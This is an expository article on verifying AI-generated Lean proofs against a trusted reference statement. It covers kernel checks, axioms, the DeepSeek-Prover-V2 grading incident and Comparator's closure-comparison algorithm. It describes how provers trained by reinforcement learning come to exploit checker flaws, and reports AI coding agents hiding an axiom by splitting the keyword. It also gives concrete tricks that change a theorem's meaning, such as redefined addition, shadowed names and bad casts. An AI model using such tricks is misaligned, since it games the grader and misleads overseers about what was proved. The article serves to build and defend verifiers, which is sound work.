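# Checking Machine-Generated Lean Proofs Against a Fixed Reference Statement

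## What Lean checks when it accepts a proof, and what it does not check

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer checks. The Lean FRO, a non-profit, develops the current version, Lean 4. Most mathematics written in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large library that volunteers maintain. AI developers train language models to write Lean proofs, partly because a program can grade them without a human reader.

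When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes some formal statement. Anyone who receives the proof from a stranger or a model still has to check that this is the statement they asked for. People usually do this by keeping a trusted copy of the statement, called the reference statement, and having a program compare it with the submission, which is the Lean code the untrusted prover supplies. SafeVerify and the Lean FRO's Comparator are two such programs. Understanding their design requires knowing what Lean itself does with a theorem.

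### One theorem, from source text to compiled file

Suppose a file contains this line, which states that adding zero to a natural number changes nothing:

```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by rfl
```

Lean parses the text and then elaborates it. Elaboration is the step that turns written source into a fully explicit term and fills in everything the author left unsaid. With a few technical annotations removed, the statement becomes:

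```lean
∀ (n : Nat), @Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) n
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0))) n
```

`Eq Nat` is equality between natural numbers. The plus sign has become `HAdd.hAdd`, a general addition that has no meaning until a definition specifies how to add values of the given type. Here `instAddNat` specifies ordinary addition of natural numbers. It is an instance, a registered definition that Lean picks automatically to give meaning to notation. The author typed none of these names, and Lean chose `instAddNat` by searching the instances available at that point in the file.

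The part after `:=` goes through the same step. `rfl` is a tactic, a small program that constructs a proof, and here it produces the term `fun n => Eq.refl (n + 0)`, where `Eq.refl` proves that a thing equals itself. The explicit statement and proof terms then go to the kernel, the small program inside Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel computes what the proof term proves, `n + 0 = n + 0`, and compares it with the declared statement, `n + 0 = n`. The two differ as written, so the kernel unfolds the instances until it reaches the definition of addition, one clause of which makes `n + 0` compute to `n`. Terms that the kernel can match by unfolding and computing in this way are definitionally equal, so it accepts the proof. The same proof would fail for `0 + n = n`, which needs induction, because addition on natural numbers recurses on its second argument and `0 + n` does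 not compute any further.

According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it.

After the check, Lean adds `add_nothing` to the environment, which holds all the constants (named definitions, theorems and axioms) loaded at that point. At the end of the file, Lean writes the new constants to an .olean file, a compiled binary form of the source. A file that imports this one loads the constants from the .olean file without sending them through the kernel again. Otherwise, every import of Mathlib would recheck all of it. Separate tools can recheck the stored declarations by passing them through the kernel one by one, which is called a replay.

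The kernel checks an explicit term, not the characters `n + 0 = n`. If something earlier in the file had changed which instance the plus sign finds, the kernel would check a different statement just as faithfully. It also cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended English sentence. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) measures how often this second limitation matters in practice. Automatic checks over 13 variants of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, there was a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the "theorem" or hypotheses that no object can satisfy. The counts are not error rates, because several of the variants are copies of one another, but they do show that kernel-checked proofs of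 badly written problems are common.

### Sorry, axioms and compiled code

An author can write `sorry` in place of any missing proof or definition, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. Internally, Lean replaces `sorry` with an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The kernel accepts this because a proof from an axiom is a valid proof from that axiom. The warning appears only at the declaration that contains `sorry`, so if lemma A ends in `sorry` and theorem B cites A, B compiles without a warning.

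The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient of a type by a relation, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` gives an element of any nonempty type, and Lean uses it to derive the law of excluded middle. For `add_nothing` the list is empty. If the list includes any other axiom, the theorem depends on a further assumption, and an author can declare any assumption as an axiom, including the statement to be proved.

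The tactic `native_decide` is a legitimate convenience that adds further axioms to a proof. A program can settle some statements by calculation, such as the claim that a particular large number is prime. The tactic `decide` has the kernel do the calculation step by step, which is slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and takes the answer as given, so anyone who relies on the proof also relies on the compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known bugs in this route have yielded proofs of `False`, the proposition that has no proof. Mario Carneiro, who wrote an independent checker for Lean, considers even "trusting the compiler" too generous a description. His *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) explains that library authors can tell the compiler to replace a definition with a faster routine, so the trust extends to an open-ended set of such replacements.

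Lean 4.29.0 changed the trace that `native_decide` leaves in a proof, as *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced. Up to Lean 4.28.0, the proof contained a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and the kernel itself called the compiled code. `#print axioms` listed that axiom and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The tactic now runs each calculation and asserts its result as a new axiom with an automatically generated name, such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. A grading script that searches for the two old names will therefore miss `native_decide` in proofs checked with Lean 4.29.0 or later. A script that permits only the three standard axioms works before and after the change.

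### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference (version 4.32.0-rc1) distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt aims at a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and the tactics behind it may have bugs, but none of its code is there only to bypass the system. A malicious attempt contains code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The chapter explicitly includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class.

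The classification does not depend on intent, so it applies to the output of a language model even though the word sounds harsh. Developers commonly train provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful patterns more frequent. If the checker has a flaw that lets a bad proof pass, random search over millions of attempts is enough to find it, and training then reinforces the pattern that exploits it. The person checking is then in much the same position as with a human cheat, since in both cases the submission may contain exactly what the checker misses.

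The chapter goes on to describe four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What a clean result confirms | What it assumes about the statement and its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick marks in the editor, or a build without errors or warnings | Lean elaborated the statement with the notation and instances of the file and its imports, and the kernel accepted a proof; this theorem has no open goals and no `sorry` of its own | The formal statement means what the reader takes it to mean; the library authors are honest, checked the meaning of their own theorems and used no unsound axioms |
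| `#print axioms` | In addition, nothing that the theorem depends on contains a `sorry` or a custom axiom, provided that only the three standard axioms appear | The statement means what the reader takes it to mean; the library authors are honest |
| lean4checker (now `leanchecker`) with the `--fresh` option | In addition, the declarations stored in the .olean files pass the kernel a second time, which exposes theorems that some code added to the environment unchecked | The statement means what the reader takes it to mean; no import has compromised the machine or used Lean's extensibility to change how the statement reads; the .olean files are well formed |
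| Comparator with external checkers | In addition, the proof passes one or more kernels outside the sandbox that contained the build, and its statement matches the one in a trusted file | The statement in the trusted file is correct; the sandbox holds |

The tool in the third row, lean4checker, has changed since the chapter was written. According to Lean's *Deprecated* notice on the old repository, it is now part of Lean and comes as `leanchecker` with every toolchain (an exact release of Lean with its compiler and build tool) from v4.28.0 on. The command `lake env leanchecker --fresh` followed by a module name replays every constant, including imported ones, into an empty environment. Without `--fresh`, the tool accepts the imports without replaying them, which is much faster. It reruns Lean's own kernel, so it does not protect against a bug in that kernel. For that, the chapter points to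 independently written checkers, including nanoda, a Rust kernel that Comparator can run beside the official one.

Each check in the first three rows adds assurance about the proof but leaves a human to check the statement, in a file that the prover may have written. In the last row, the statement comes from somewhere else. The chapter reserves that level for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

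### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

Many Lean users saw the need for that last step in the spring of 2025. At the end of April, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. On Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, pointed out that the model seemed to have set a record on PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The claimed total was 49 problems, far more than any earlier system had solved.

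The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, remarked that two proofs in an appendix of DeepSeek's paper had no substantive step except a call to `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal and suggests it. If no lemma finishes the goal, the tactic lists partial suggestions and closes the goal with a `sorry`, which lets the author keep working but leaves the proof unfinished. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs and found them incomplete. Others could not get them to compile, so it was unclear how DeepSeek's own check had passed them.

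A third proof was a clearer example. Auguste Poiroux had used Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, to rerun all of DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition-style problems, and at first found nothing wrong. Monticone then pointed to a solution that also ended in `apply?`. It produced the warning about `sorry` in a newer version of Lean but no warning in 4.9.0.

A few days later, Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, summarized the findings in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025). He described a fault in Lean's front end, which processes source text before anything reaches the kernel. When a proof combined `apply?` with a jump between universe levels (the layers into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradox), Lean 4.9.0 dropped the warning, did not send the proof to the kernel and did not add the theorem to the environment,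 yet the file compiled without an error message. Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one for miniF2F and two PutnamBench solutions from the small model, and expected the miniF2F score to fall by one problem. DeepSeek had apparently checked its proofs only through the Lean REPL, a program that feeds source text to Lean and collects the messages. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the repair to Lean 4.20.0.

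The kernel had not accepted an invalid proof, and Patrick Massot, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, objected in the thread when Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug. That distinction is little help to someone counting solved problems. Rute considered which of the standard checks would have caught the problem. A plain build would not have. `#print axioms` would have, but only by accident, because it would have reported an error that no theorem of that name existed. The replay with lean4checker would have passed on its own, because it checks whatever is in the .olean file, and the bad theorem was not in it. Carneiro later made the general point that a well-formed .olean file "could just be empty". Rute thought the right check was an autograder that Rob Lewis had written for marking students' homework, which looks up each theorem of the assignment in the submission.

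Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address this bug. This seems to conflict with the manual, which says that Comparator looks for the proved theorem and matches its statement against the trusted one. If the theorem is missing, there is nothing to match.

*LeanTree* (2025) describes a related failure. An automated prover produced 12 incorrect proofs in the validation half of miniF2F, and an older Lean REPL accepted them because its step-by-step mode did not pass the steps to the kernel. An update in April 2025 fixed this but introduced a smaller problem, in which the REPL rejected some valid proofs that split into branches. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reported a proof by the small DeepSeek model for problem B5 of the 1997 Putnam competition. The proof again relied on `apply?`, but it compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`, which it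 does not contain. The paper attributes this to the same bug in Lean 4.9.0. However, `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx` for the proof, so a theorem with the proof's name must have been in the environment, whereas in the case Rute described the theorem was absent.

A grader has to catch both, and searching for error messages or suspicious words catches neither. After compilation, it has to check that the environment contains a theorem with the expected name and inspect that theorem's axioms. It then has to check what the theorem states, because a prover that can make a theorem go missing by chance might also change a theorem's statement. Rute raised the possibility that the next bug might replace the intended theorem with a different one, triggered by a powerful tactic that no reader would find suspicious.

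### Rute's proposal for an official check

On 7 May 2025, in *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) proposed that the Lean FRO adopt a tool for checking submitted proofs against a reference. The tool would work on compiled terms, as lean4checker does, and pass them through a trusted kernel. It would determine which axioms each declaration's proof uses without relying on `#print axioms`, which Rute regarded as user-interface code with a record of bugs. It would also do something new, which was to confirm that declarations with the same name in the submission and the reference have the same type, that is, the same statement. To show that existing tools did not check this, Rute gave a two-line file that redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The file passes a build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`.

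Rute wanted the comparison to cover three situations. In the simplest, the statement is fixed and the submission may add its own lemmas, definitions and tactics. In a harder one, a definition is left blank as well as a proof, as in competition problems that ask for an answer. In the third, some lemmas in a large project are still `sorry`, and the tool should confirm that a proof relies on no other gaps. He was willing to accept that a cautious tool would reject some valid proofs, but asked that any wrong acceptance be treated like a kernel bug. Two prototypes existed, Lewis's autograder and SafeVerify (by a developer known as GasStationManager), but the Lean FRO supported neither.

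The objections were mostly practical. Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could serve everybody, because a complete replay of the environment suits a high-profile result but is too slow for a training loop or a website that marks exercises. Rute suggested that the tool reuse compiled library files for everyday checks and replay everything from the beginning only occasionally and for final results. Carneiro disagreed with Rute about axioms. In his view, the code behind `#print axioms` is correct as long as the kernel could have constructed the environment it reads, and a replay guarantees that. SafeVerify already ran the replay before the axiom check.

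Carneiro also had reservations about the comparison itself, because Lean does not handle two environments well when neither extends the other, and because a submission could simply cite a reference theorem whose proof is `sorry`. He suggested writing the reference as a definition, `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...`, and having the kernel check whether the submitted theorem has that type. This needs no new machinery and would allow any difference in wording that the kernel can resolve by computation. Rute replied that it becomes awkward when the prover must also supply a definition, and Carneiro conceded that it works poorly for definitions that range over several universe levels. The manual now ranks Comparator highest among its checking methods. Comparator follows the main point of Rute's outline by keeping the statement in a trusted file and comparing it with a separate submission.

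## How a theorem can keep its wording and change its meaning

Rute's file that proves `1 + 0 = 0` has only two lines. As the Zulip archive displays it, the first line does not compile, because `Nat.mul` is a bare function and an instance has to wrap its function in a structure. Angle brackets supply the wrapping:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
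```

`Add Nat` is the type of structures that hold an addition function for natural numbers. The usual instance, `instAddNat`, holds `Nat.add`. Rute's first line registers another instance, `instNatAdd`, which holds `Nat.mul`. When several instances fit, Lean normally tries the most recently declared one first, so it uses `instNatAdd` for the plus sign in the theorem. The expression `1 + 0` then unfolds to `Nat.mul 1 0`, which computes to 0, and `rfl` closes the goal.

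With the numerals abbreviated, these are the explicit statements that Lean produces from the same text without and with the extra line:

```lean
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 1 0) 0  -- without
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0) 0  -- with
```

They differ in one name. With `instAddNat` the statement is false, and with `instNatAdd` it is true.

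The build, lean4checker and `#print axioms` should find no problem with this file, because both lines are legal Lean, the instance is well formed, the proof fits its statement, and multiplying 1 by 0 needs no axioms. Rute noted that `#check foo`, which prints the theorem's statement, and `#print foo`, which also prints the proof, don't help either, since both display `1 + 0 = 0`.

A theorem can keep its wording and change its meaning because Lean's printer shows `HAdd.hAdd` as a plus sign and leaves out the instance. Lean's developer documentation gives the example of two hash-map types that differ only in an instance. Both print as `HashMap Nat Nat`, so a type error would show `HashMap Nat Nat` as both the actual and the expected type. For such messages Lean turns on the option `pp.explicit`, which prints the hidden arguments. Anyone can set the same option before `#check foo` and see `instNatAdd`,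 but only someone who already suspects the plus sign is likely to do so.

The word `local` limits the instance to the current file, which makes the trick harder to notice from other files. In a file that imports this one, the plus sign means addition again, but `#check foo` still prints `1 + 0 = 0`. The discrepancy appears only if someone tries to use `foo` to prove `1 + 0 = 0` there, and Lean reports a type mismatch.

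The same trick works on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lee (2025), in *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances*, gave natural numbers a new power operation that always returns 1. The theorem then reduces to 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which a simplification tactic proves. In the same thread, Matt Diamond redefined the numeral 0 to stand for 1, after which `(1 : Nat) = 0` holds by `rfl`.

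People in the thread looked for a simple defence. Kevin Buzzard suggested proving the basic facts about each operation, such as the Peano axioms for addition. Daniel Weber replied that a file could still redefine the power operation after proving them. Yakov Pechersky had suggested a theorem about squares as a test, and noted that an instance could behave correctly for exponent 2 and wrongly for all others. Lee observed that writing the statement with `Nat.pow` and `Nat.add` instead of the symbols avoids the problem, because a file cannot redefine a constant that already exists, but few people would want to read mathematics in that form.

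### Definitions, names and notation

An author can also leave the symbols alone and change a definition that the statement uses. The following lines "prove" that there are infinitely many primes:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := 2 ≤ n
theorem many_primes (n : Nat) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨n + 2, by omega, Nat.le_add_left 2 n⟩
```

A correct definition would add that the only divisors of `n` are 1 and `n` itself. The theorem elaborates to the same explicit term with either definition, "for every `n` there is a `p` with `n < p` and `IsPrime p`", so even `pp.explicit` doesn't reveal the difference. The difference is in the body of the constant `IsPrime`, and a checker has to inspect the definitions the statement uses to find it.

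Someone who reads the source will notice a changed definition if it is nearby and short. In *Vibe coding safety*, Buhai (2025), a postdoc in theoretical computer science, describes having an AI system formalise a linear algebra result and then reading in detail the two custom definitions in the main statement. Reading becomes harder when the definitions rest on further definitions. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on how Lean's kernel works, gives the example of an adversary who changes a deep dependency that the referee will not examine. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) found the statement of one large AI-written proof easy to trace. The statement, a strong form of the prime number theorem proved by the AI system Gauss, used a single definition from outside Mathlib, which itself depended only on Mathlib. Rute still asked whether one can trust Mathlib's definitions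 blindly, and suggested tracing them back to common definitions with many theorems about them.

A name in a statement may also come to refer to something else. Lean groups names into namespaces, and the command `open` lets a file use the short form of a name, so that `sqrt` can stand for `Real.sqrt`. An example from Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, their description of a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, comes down to this:

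```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
```

The theorem elaborates to `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`, whereas the reference uses Mathlib's real square root. A reader who looks only at the theorem sees `sqrt`, and `open` lines are common in Lean files. Lean's printer shortens the name to `sqrt` while the namespace is open and displays `hack.sqrt` elsewhere.

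Notation offers another route to the equation that Rute proved:

```lean
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul
theorem foo' : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Lean now translates the plus sign directly to multiplication, and the statement elaborates to `@Eq Nat (Nat.mul 1 0) 0`, with no `HAdd.hAdd` and no instance. Inside the file, the printer applies the new notation in reverse and displays `1 + 0 = 0`. In a file that imports this one, the local notation does not apply and the printout contains `Nat.mul`, so in this case a reader can see the change by printing the statement there.

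Altenkirch (2025), in *shadowing prelude operations*, wanted to redefine `!`, `&&` and `||` for a logic course and got an error about an ambiguous term because the old notation was still active. Floris van Doorn's solution was to add `(priority := high)` to the new notation. The error protects users who redefine notation without thinking about the existing one, but adding this setting to the same line removes the protection.

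Coercions, the conversions that Lean inserts when a value has one type and the context needs another, allow something similar. Mathematicians treat a natural number as an integer without comment, while Lean inserts a function call, `Nat.cast`, and finds its meaning through an instance:

```lean
local instance badCast : NatCast Int := ⟨fun _ => 0⟩
theorem all_zero (n : Nat) : (n : Int) = 0 := rfl
```

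The statement becomes `@Eq Int (@Nat.cast Int badCast n) 0`, which holds for every natural number `n` because `badCast` sends them all to zero. Lean's printer shows any such cast as an arrow, so it displays `↑n = 0` both inside the file and outside it. The change is even harder to spot in the source than with a plus sign, because in many statements the author writes no cast and Lean inserts it.

### Added hypotheses, restated theorems and changed libraries

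Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions once and use them in all the theorems that follow. An assumption declared in this way becomes part of a theorem without appearing in its text:

```lean
variable (h : 2 < 1)
include h
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := by omega
```

A theorem written as `one_eq_two : 1 = 2` has the full statement `2 < 1 → 1 = 2` if an earlier `variable` line declares `h : 2 < 1` and an `include` line adds it to the theorem. The full statement is true because 2 is not less than 1. Older versions of Lean added any variable that the proof used, so the file needed no `include` line. Even now, assumptions in square brackets, which Lean treats as instances, can be added without one if they concern a variable that the statement mentions. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) counts inconsistent variables before the theorem as a simple way to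 make a false proof look believable. In a long file, a reader can easily miss the `variable` line because it may be hundreds of lines above the theorem. Lean's printed statement, `one_eq_two (h : 2 < 1) : 1 = 2`, shows the hypothesis in full.

The bluntest change is to write a different theorem under the expected name. Suppose the task is to prove `a - b + b = a` for natural numbers. In Lean subtraction on the naturals stops at zero, so `2 - 3 + 3` is 3 and the statement is false. A prover that wants to finish may submit this:

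```lean
theorem sub_back (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The statement has become `∀ (a b : Nat), b ≤ a → a - b + b = a`. A mathematician would probably make the same repair, but the result is a weaker theorem than the one in the task. Anyone who compares the source or the printout with the original can see the extra hypothesis, but someone who only counts compiled files and expected names will miss it.

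The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who announce a Lean proof, covers two further versions of this mistake. An author can define a complicated proposition that is not the Riemann hypothesis, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it. An author can also confuse stating a proposition with proving it. The line `def claim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5` compiles without a warning because it only names a false proposition.

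Restatement seems to be common when the prover also writes the formal statement. In the self-published GitHub write-up *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) ran Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean prover, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's collection in analysis. Aristotle produced compiled proofs without `sorry` for 97.6 per cent of them, but only 67.3 per cent of the formal statements matched the problem, and that second figure depends on a judgement about meaning. Aristotle had to translate the problems from English, whereas a prover that only has to copy a given formal statement has fewer chances to go wrong, so the 67.3 per cent figure does not carry over to that setting.

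Finally, the text of the whole submission can stay the same while a library changes beneath it. Suppose an imported file defines a function for halving a number, and the submission proves something about it:

```lean
def half (n : Nat) : Nat := n / 2   -- in the imported file
theorem half_le (n : Nat) : half n ≤ n := by unfold half; omega
```

Division of natural numbers rounds down, so `half 3` is 1. If a later release of the library changes the body of `half` to `(n + 1) / 2`, which rounds up, the theorem and its proof still compile and the explicit statement is still `half n ≤ n`, but the theorem is now about a different function. The change appears only in the library's source, not in the submitted source or the printed statement. Projects guard against this by recording exact library versions.

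Instances can also come from a library. Jam (2021), in *why allow multiple instances per data type?*, worried that a remote dependency might declare a second instance with a higher priority and silently change which operation a program uses. Jam noted that Haskell, a programming language with a similar mechanism, allows at most one instance per type. In Lee's thread, Johan Commelin pointed out that if the trusted statement is in a separate file that imports the submitted proof, instances from the proof can change what the statement means. The proof has to import the trusted file instead, or a new file has to import both.

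### Whether a printed statement can be trusted

A reader might ask Lean to display what it has proved instead of searching the source, but this fails in several of the examples above. Other proof assistants can have the same problem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* discusses it under the name Pollack consistency, an idea that Freek Wiedijk explored in a 2012 paper. He was concerned about users who believe that a system has proved a certain theorem and are "misled about what it is that the system has actually done". In a mailing-list message about the paper, Kubota cites a narrower, testable criterion, which is that the system correctly parses the formulas it prints. Wiedijk's paper examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other proof assistants in this way.

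Lean prints Rute's theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. In a fresh file, this text elaborates to a statement about ordinary addition, which is a different theorem, so Lean fails the round-trip test. Below the theorem in Rute's own file, the text elaborates to exactly the original term because the altered instance is active there. A test run inside the submission can therefore pass while the reader still misunderstands the plus sign. Passing does not guarantee a correct reading in general either, because a system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" back as "true" would pass every time.

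According to the book, a correct checker that allows only the three standard axioms should never accept a proof of `False`. But a minimal checker does not guard against logically sound declarations designed to fool a human. Besides altered dependencies, the book mentions Unicode lookalikes, which are different characters that look the same on screen. Lean allows Greek letters in names, and in most fonts a capital nu looks exactly like a Latin N, so a file could introduce a type that looks like `Nat` but is something else. A human reader would not see the difference in either the source or the printout.

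The chapter *Future work and open issues* explains why a repair is difficult. Lean 4 lets users change its syntax, macros and printer, and the chapter credits these features with much of Lean's success in large projects. To be readable, a trustworthy printer would have to reproduce all of the user's notation, so people would have to trust a much larger program. One could trust a parser instead of a printer, as the proof system Metamath Zero does, but any Lean file can modify the parser as it goes along. As a partial remedy, the Lean Language Reference mentions that some external checkers can print the raw term, which the notation in the source file does not affect. This output is easy to read for `1 + 0 = 0`, but for a theorem in analysis it can be many times longer than the source.

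### Accidents and deliberate changes

Some of these changes can happen by accident. For example, a problem might state a theorem about `sqrt 2` in a file that begins with `open Real`. A language model that copies the theorem into its own file may write `open Nat` there instead, and `sqrt` then refers to the natural-number square root, which rounds down. The statement `sqrt 2 = 1` is false in the original file and true in the copy, even though the model copied every character of the theorem correctly. Lee thought that even the redefined power operation could be accidental.

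Someone who changes a theorem's meaning by accident tends to notice. In *Trouble with a `rw`*, Mac (2022) experimented with an unusual definition of addition on the natural numbers, attaching it to the plus sign as both a notation and an instance. A later theorem stopped working until the instance was removed. Library lemmas concern the library's addition, so a proof that needs them usually breaks when the plus sign means something else. Someone who wants to deceive can avoid this by placing a local instance immediately before the final theorem, where nothing else depends on it.

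Language models sometimes produce workarounds that look deliberate. Xin and colleagues describe a case from FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., in which two AI coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, submitted solutions that used a workaround to pass a plain build. One submission assembled the keyword `axiom` from two fragments of text, so that the word never appeared in the source, and then used the new axiom to finish the proof. The submission did not change the theorem's statement, and a list of the proof's axioms would have exposed the workaround, but the case shows that a model may hide a step from anyone who searches the text.

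In the *Standards* thread, Timothy Chow argued that people should say which adversary they have in mind. He distinguished a state with almost unlimited resources, an AI model without malicious intent that is good at finding subtle bugs, and a human who refuses to admit a mistake. The altered instance produces the same explicit term whoever wrote it, so the distinction matters mainly when a human reader checks what a statement means. Such a reader knows where to look for typical slips but can hardly anticipate every trick.

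An explicit term can also change while its meaning stays the same. If an honest submission contains `local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.add⟩`, the plus sign in every later theorem refers to this new instance where Rute's file has `instNatAdd`, but it still means addition. Rute expected such cases in practice, because a submission's additional definitions may lead Lean's instance search to a different result that is equal by unfolding.

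## Deciding whether two formal statements are the same

Whether a submission's extra instance still means addition or instead means multiplication, its explicit statement differs from the reference by one name. A checking program needs a rule that never accepts multiplication in place of addition and ideally accepts an extra instance that still means addition. Source text and printed statements don't help here, so SafeVerify and Comparator work on the stored terms in two environments, one from compiling the reference and the other from compiling the submission.

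The obvious rule is to look up the theorem in both environments and compare the two types. It is too weak. Prado Cunha (2024), in *Checking equality of types between different `Environment`s*, noticed this while writing a program to grade Lean homework, because Lewis's existing autograder compared only the types. A type refers to other constants by name, and the same name can have a different definition in each file:

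```
reference:   def Foo : Prop := False     theorem exercise1 : Foo := sorry
submission:  def Foo : Prop := True      theorem exercise1 : Foo := trivial

type of exercise1 in the reference  = Foo
type of exercise1 in the submission = Foo      -- equal
body of Foo in the reference        = False
body of Foo in the submission       = True     -- different
```

Prado Cunha thought the ideal check would be recursive, comparing the two types, then the definitions of everything the types mention, and so on. Matthew Ballard advised against the effort, arguing that a determined cheat would always find another trick, and preferred to read the work of a class of 26. Reading the work is sensible for a class of that size, but a training run produces too much output for anyone to read. The recursive check is now the core of Comparator.

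### The comparison as an algorithm

The closure of a statement is the set of all constants that occur in it, in their definitions, and so on down to constants that mention nothing further. The algorithm walks through the closure and compares each constant in the reference environment `R` with the constant of the same name in the submission environment `S`:

```
same_statement(name, R, S):
    a := R[name];  b := S[name]
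    reject if either is missing
    reject if kind, universe parameters or type differ between a and b
    todo := constants in the type of a, plus constants special to the kernel
    while todo is not empty:
        take a name c out of todo; skip it if already done
        x := R[c];  y := S[c]
        reject if either is missing
        reject if kind, universe parameters or type differ between x and y
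        if x is a definition:       reject if the bodies differ
        if x is an inductive type:  reject if the constructors differ
        add to todo every constant in the type, body and constructors of x
    accept
```

A constant's kind is its category, such as theorem, definition or axiom. Universe parameters are the variables, usually `u` or `v`, that let a theorem hold for types at every universe level. The walk ends because an environment is finite and the algorithm handles each name once.

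Comparator requires all constants in the types of the target theorems, and all constants that these use in turn, to match between the two environments. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, gave much the same description when Rute (2025) asked how it worked in *FRO's new verifier*. James Hanson looked at the code and reported in Olšák's *Checking disproofs with comparator* (2026) that, for the target theorem itself, Comparator tests whether the name, universe parameters and type are literally identical. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accepts a submission only if it passes Comparator, and lists as separate requirements that the statement be identical to the trusted copy and that every declaration it depends on be identical too.

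An older version of SafeVerify, by GasStationManager, goes through the theorems and definitions declared in the target file and looks up each one in the submission, rather than following the closure. For a theorem it compares the name, the type, the universe parameters and the list of declarations in the same mutually recursive group. For a definition it also compares a safety marking and the body, except where the target's version depends on `sorry`. The rest of the closure consists of imported library constants, which SafeVerify trusts. This gives the same protection as following the closure if both files load the same library files, a condition Carneiro identified when Rute asked for an example that would break SafeVerify.

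### The redefined plus sign, step by step

Suppose the reference contains the false statement `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := sorry`, and the submission is Rute's file, in which the plus sign means multiplication. Both environments contain a theorem `foo` without universe parameters. The algorithm compares the types, finds `instAddNat` in one and `instNatAdd` in the other, and rejects the submission before examining any definitions.

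The recursive part matters if the reference itself declares the instance. A course on building arithmetic from scratch might include this line in its exercise file:

```lean
instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.add⟩
```

A student submits the same line with `Nat.mul`. Both types now contain `instNatAdd` and are identical, so the algorithm compares their constants: `Eq`, `Nat`, `HAdd.hAdd`, `instHAdd`, `instNatAdd`, `OfNat.ofNat` and `instOfNatNat`. All except `instNatAdd` come from Lean's own library and match. The body of `instNatAdd` uses `Nat.add` in the reference and `Nat.mul` in the submission, so the algorithm rejects the submission.

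Instances need no separate rule, because the kernel treats an instance as an ordinary definition with a body. The same comparison covers other changes of meaning. A shadowed `sqrt`, a high-priority notation and an added hypothesis all change the theorem's type. A weakened `IsPrime` changes a definition's body, and so does a changed `half` in a library if the two environments hold different versions of that library.

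### Theorems, inductive types and special constants in the closure

A statement can depend on theorems as well as definitions. In Lean, the number 2, as an element of the type of natural numbers below 5, is a pair of 2 and a proof that 2 is less than 5. If that proof is a named theorem, its name occurs in every statement about the pair. The choice of proof doesn't affect the meaning, because Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal. A checker therefore only has to compare the theorem's statement, as SafeVerify's older source does for theorems in the target file. According to its README, Lean FRO's *Comparator* requires all declarations used in the statement to be the same, and the README makes no exception for proofs. Comparing the proofs as well is stricter than necessary, but it doesn't make the check unsound.

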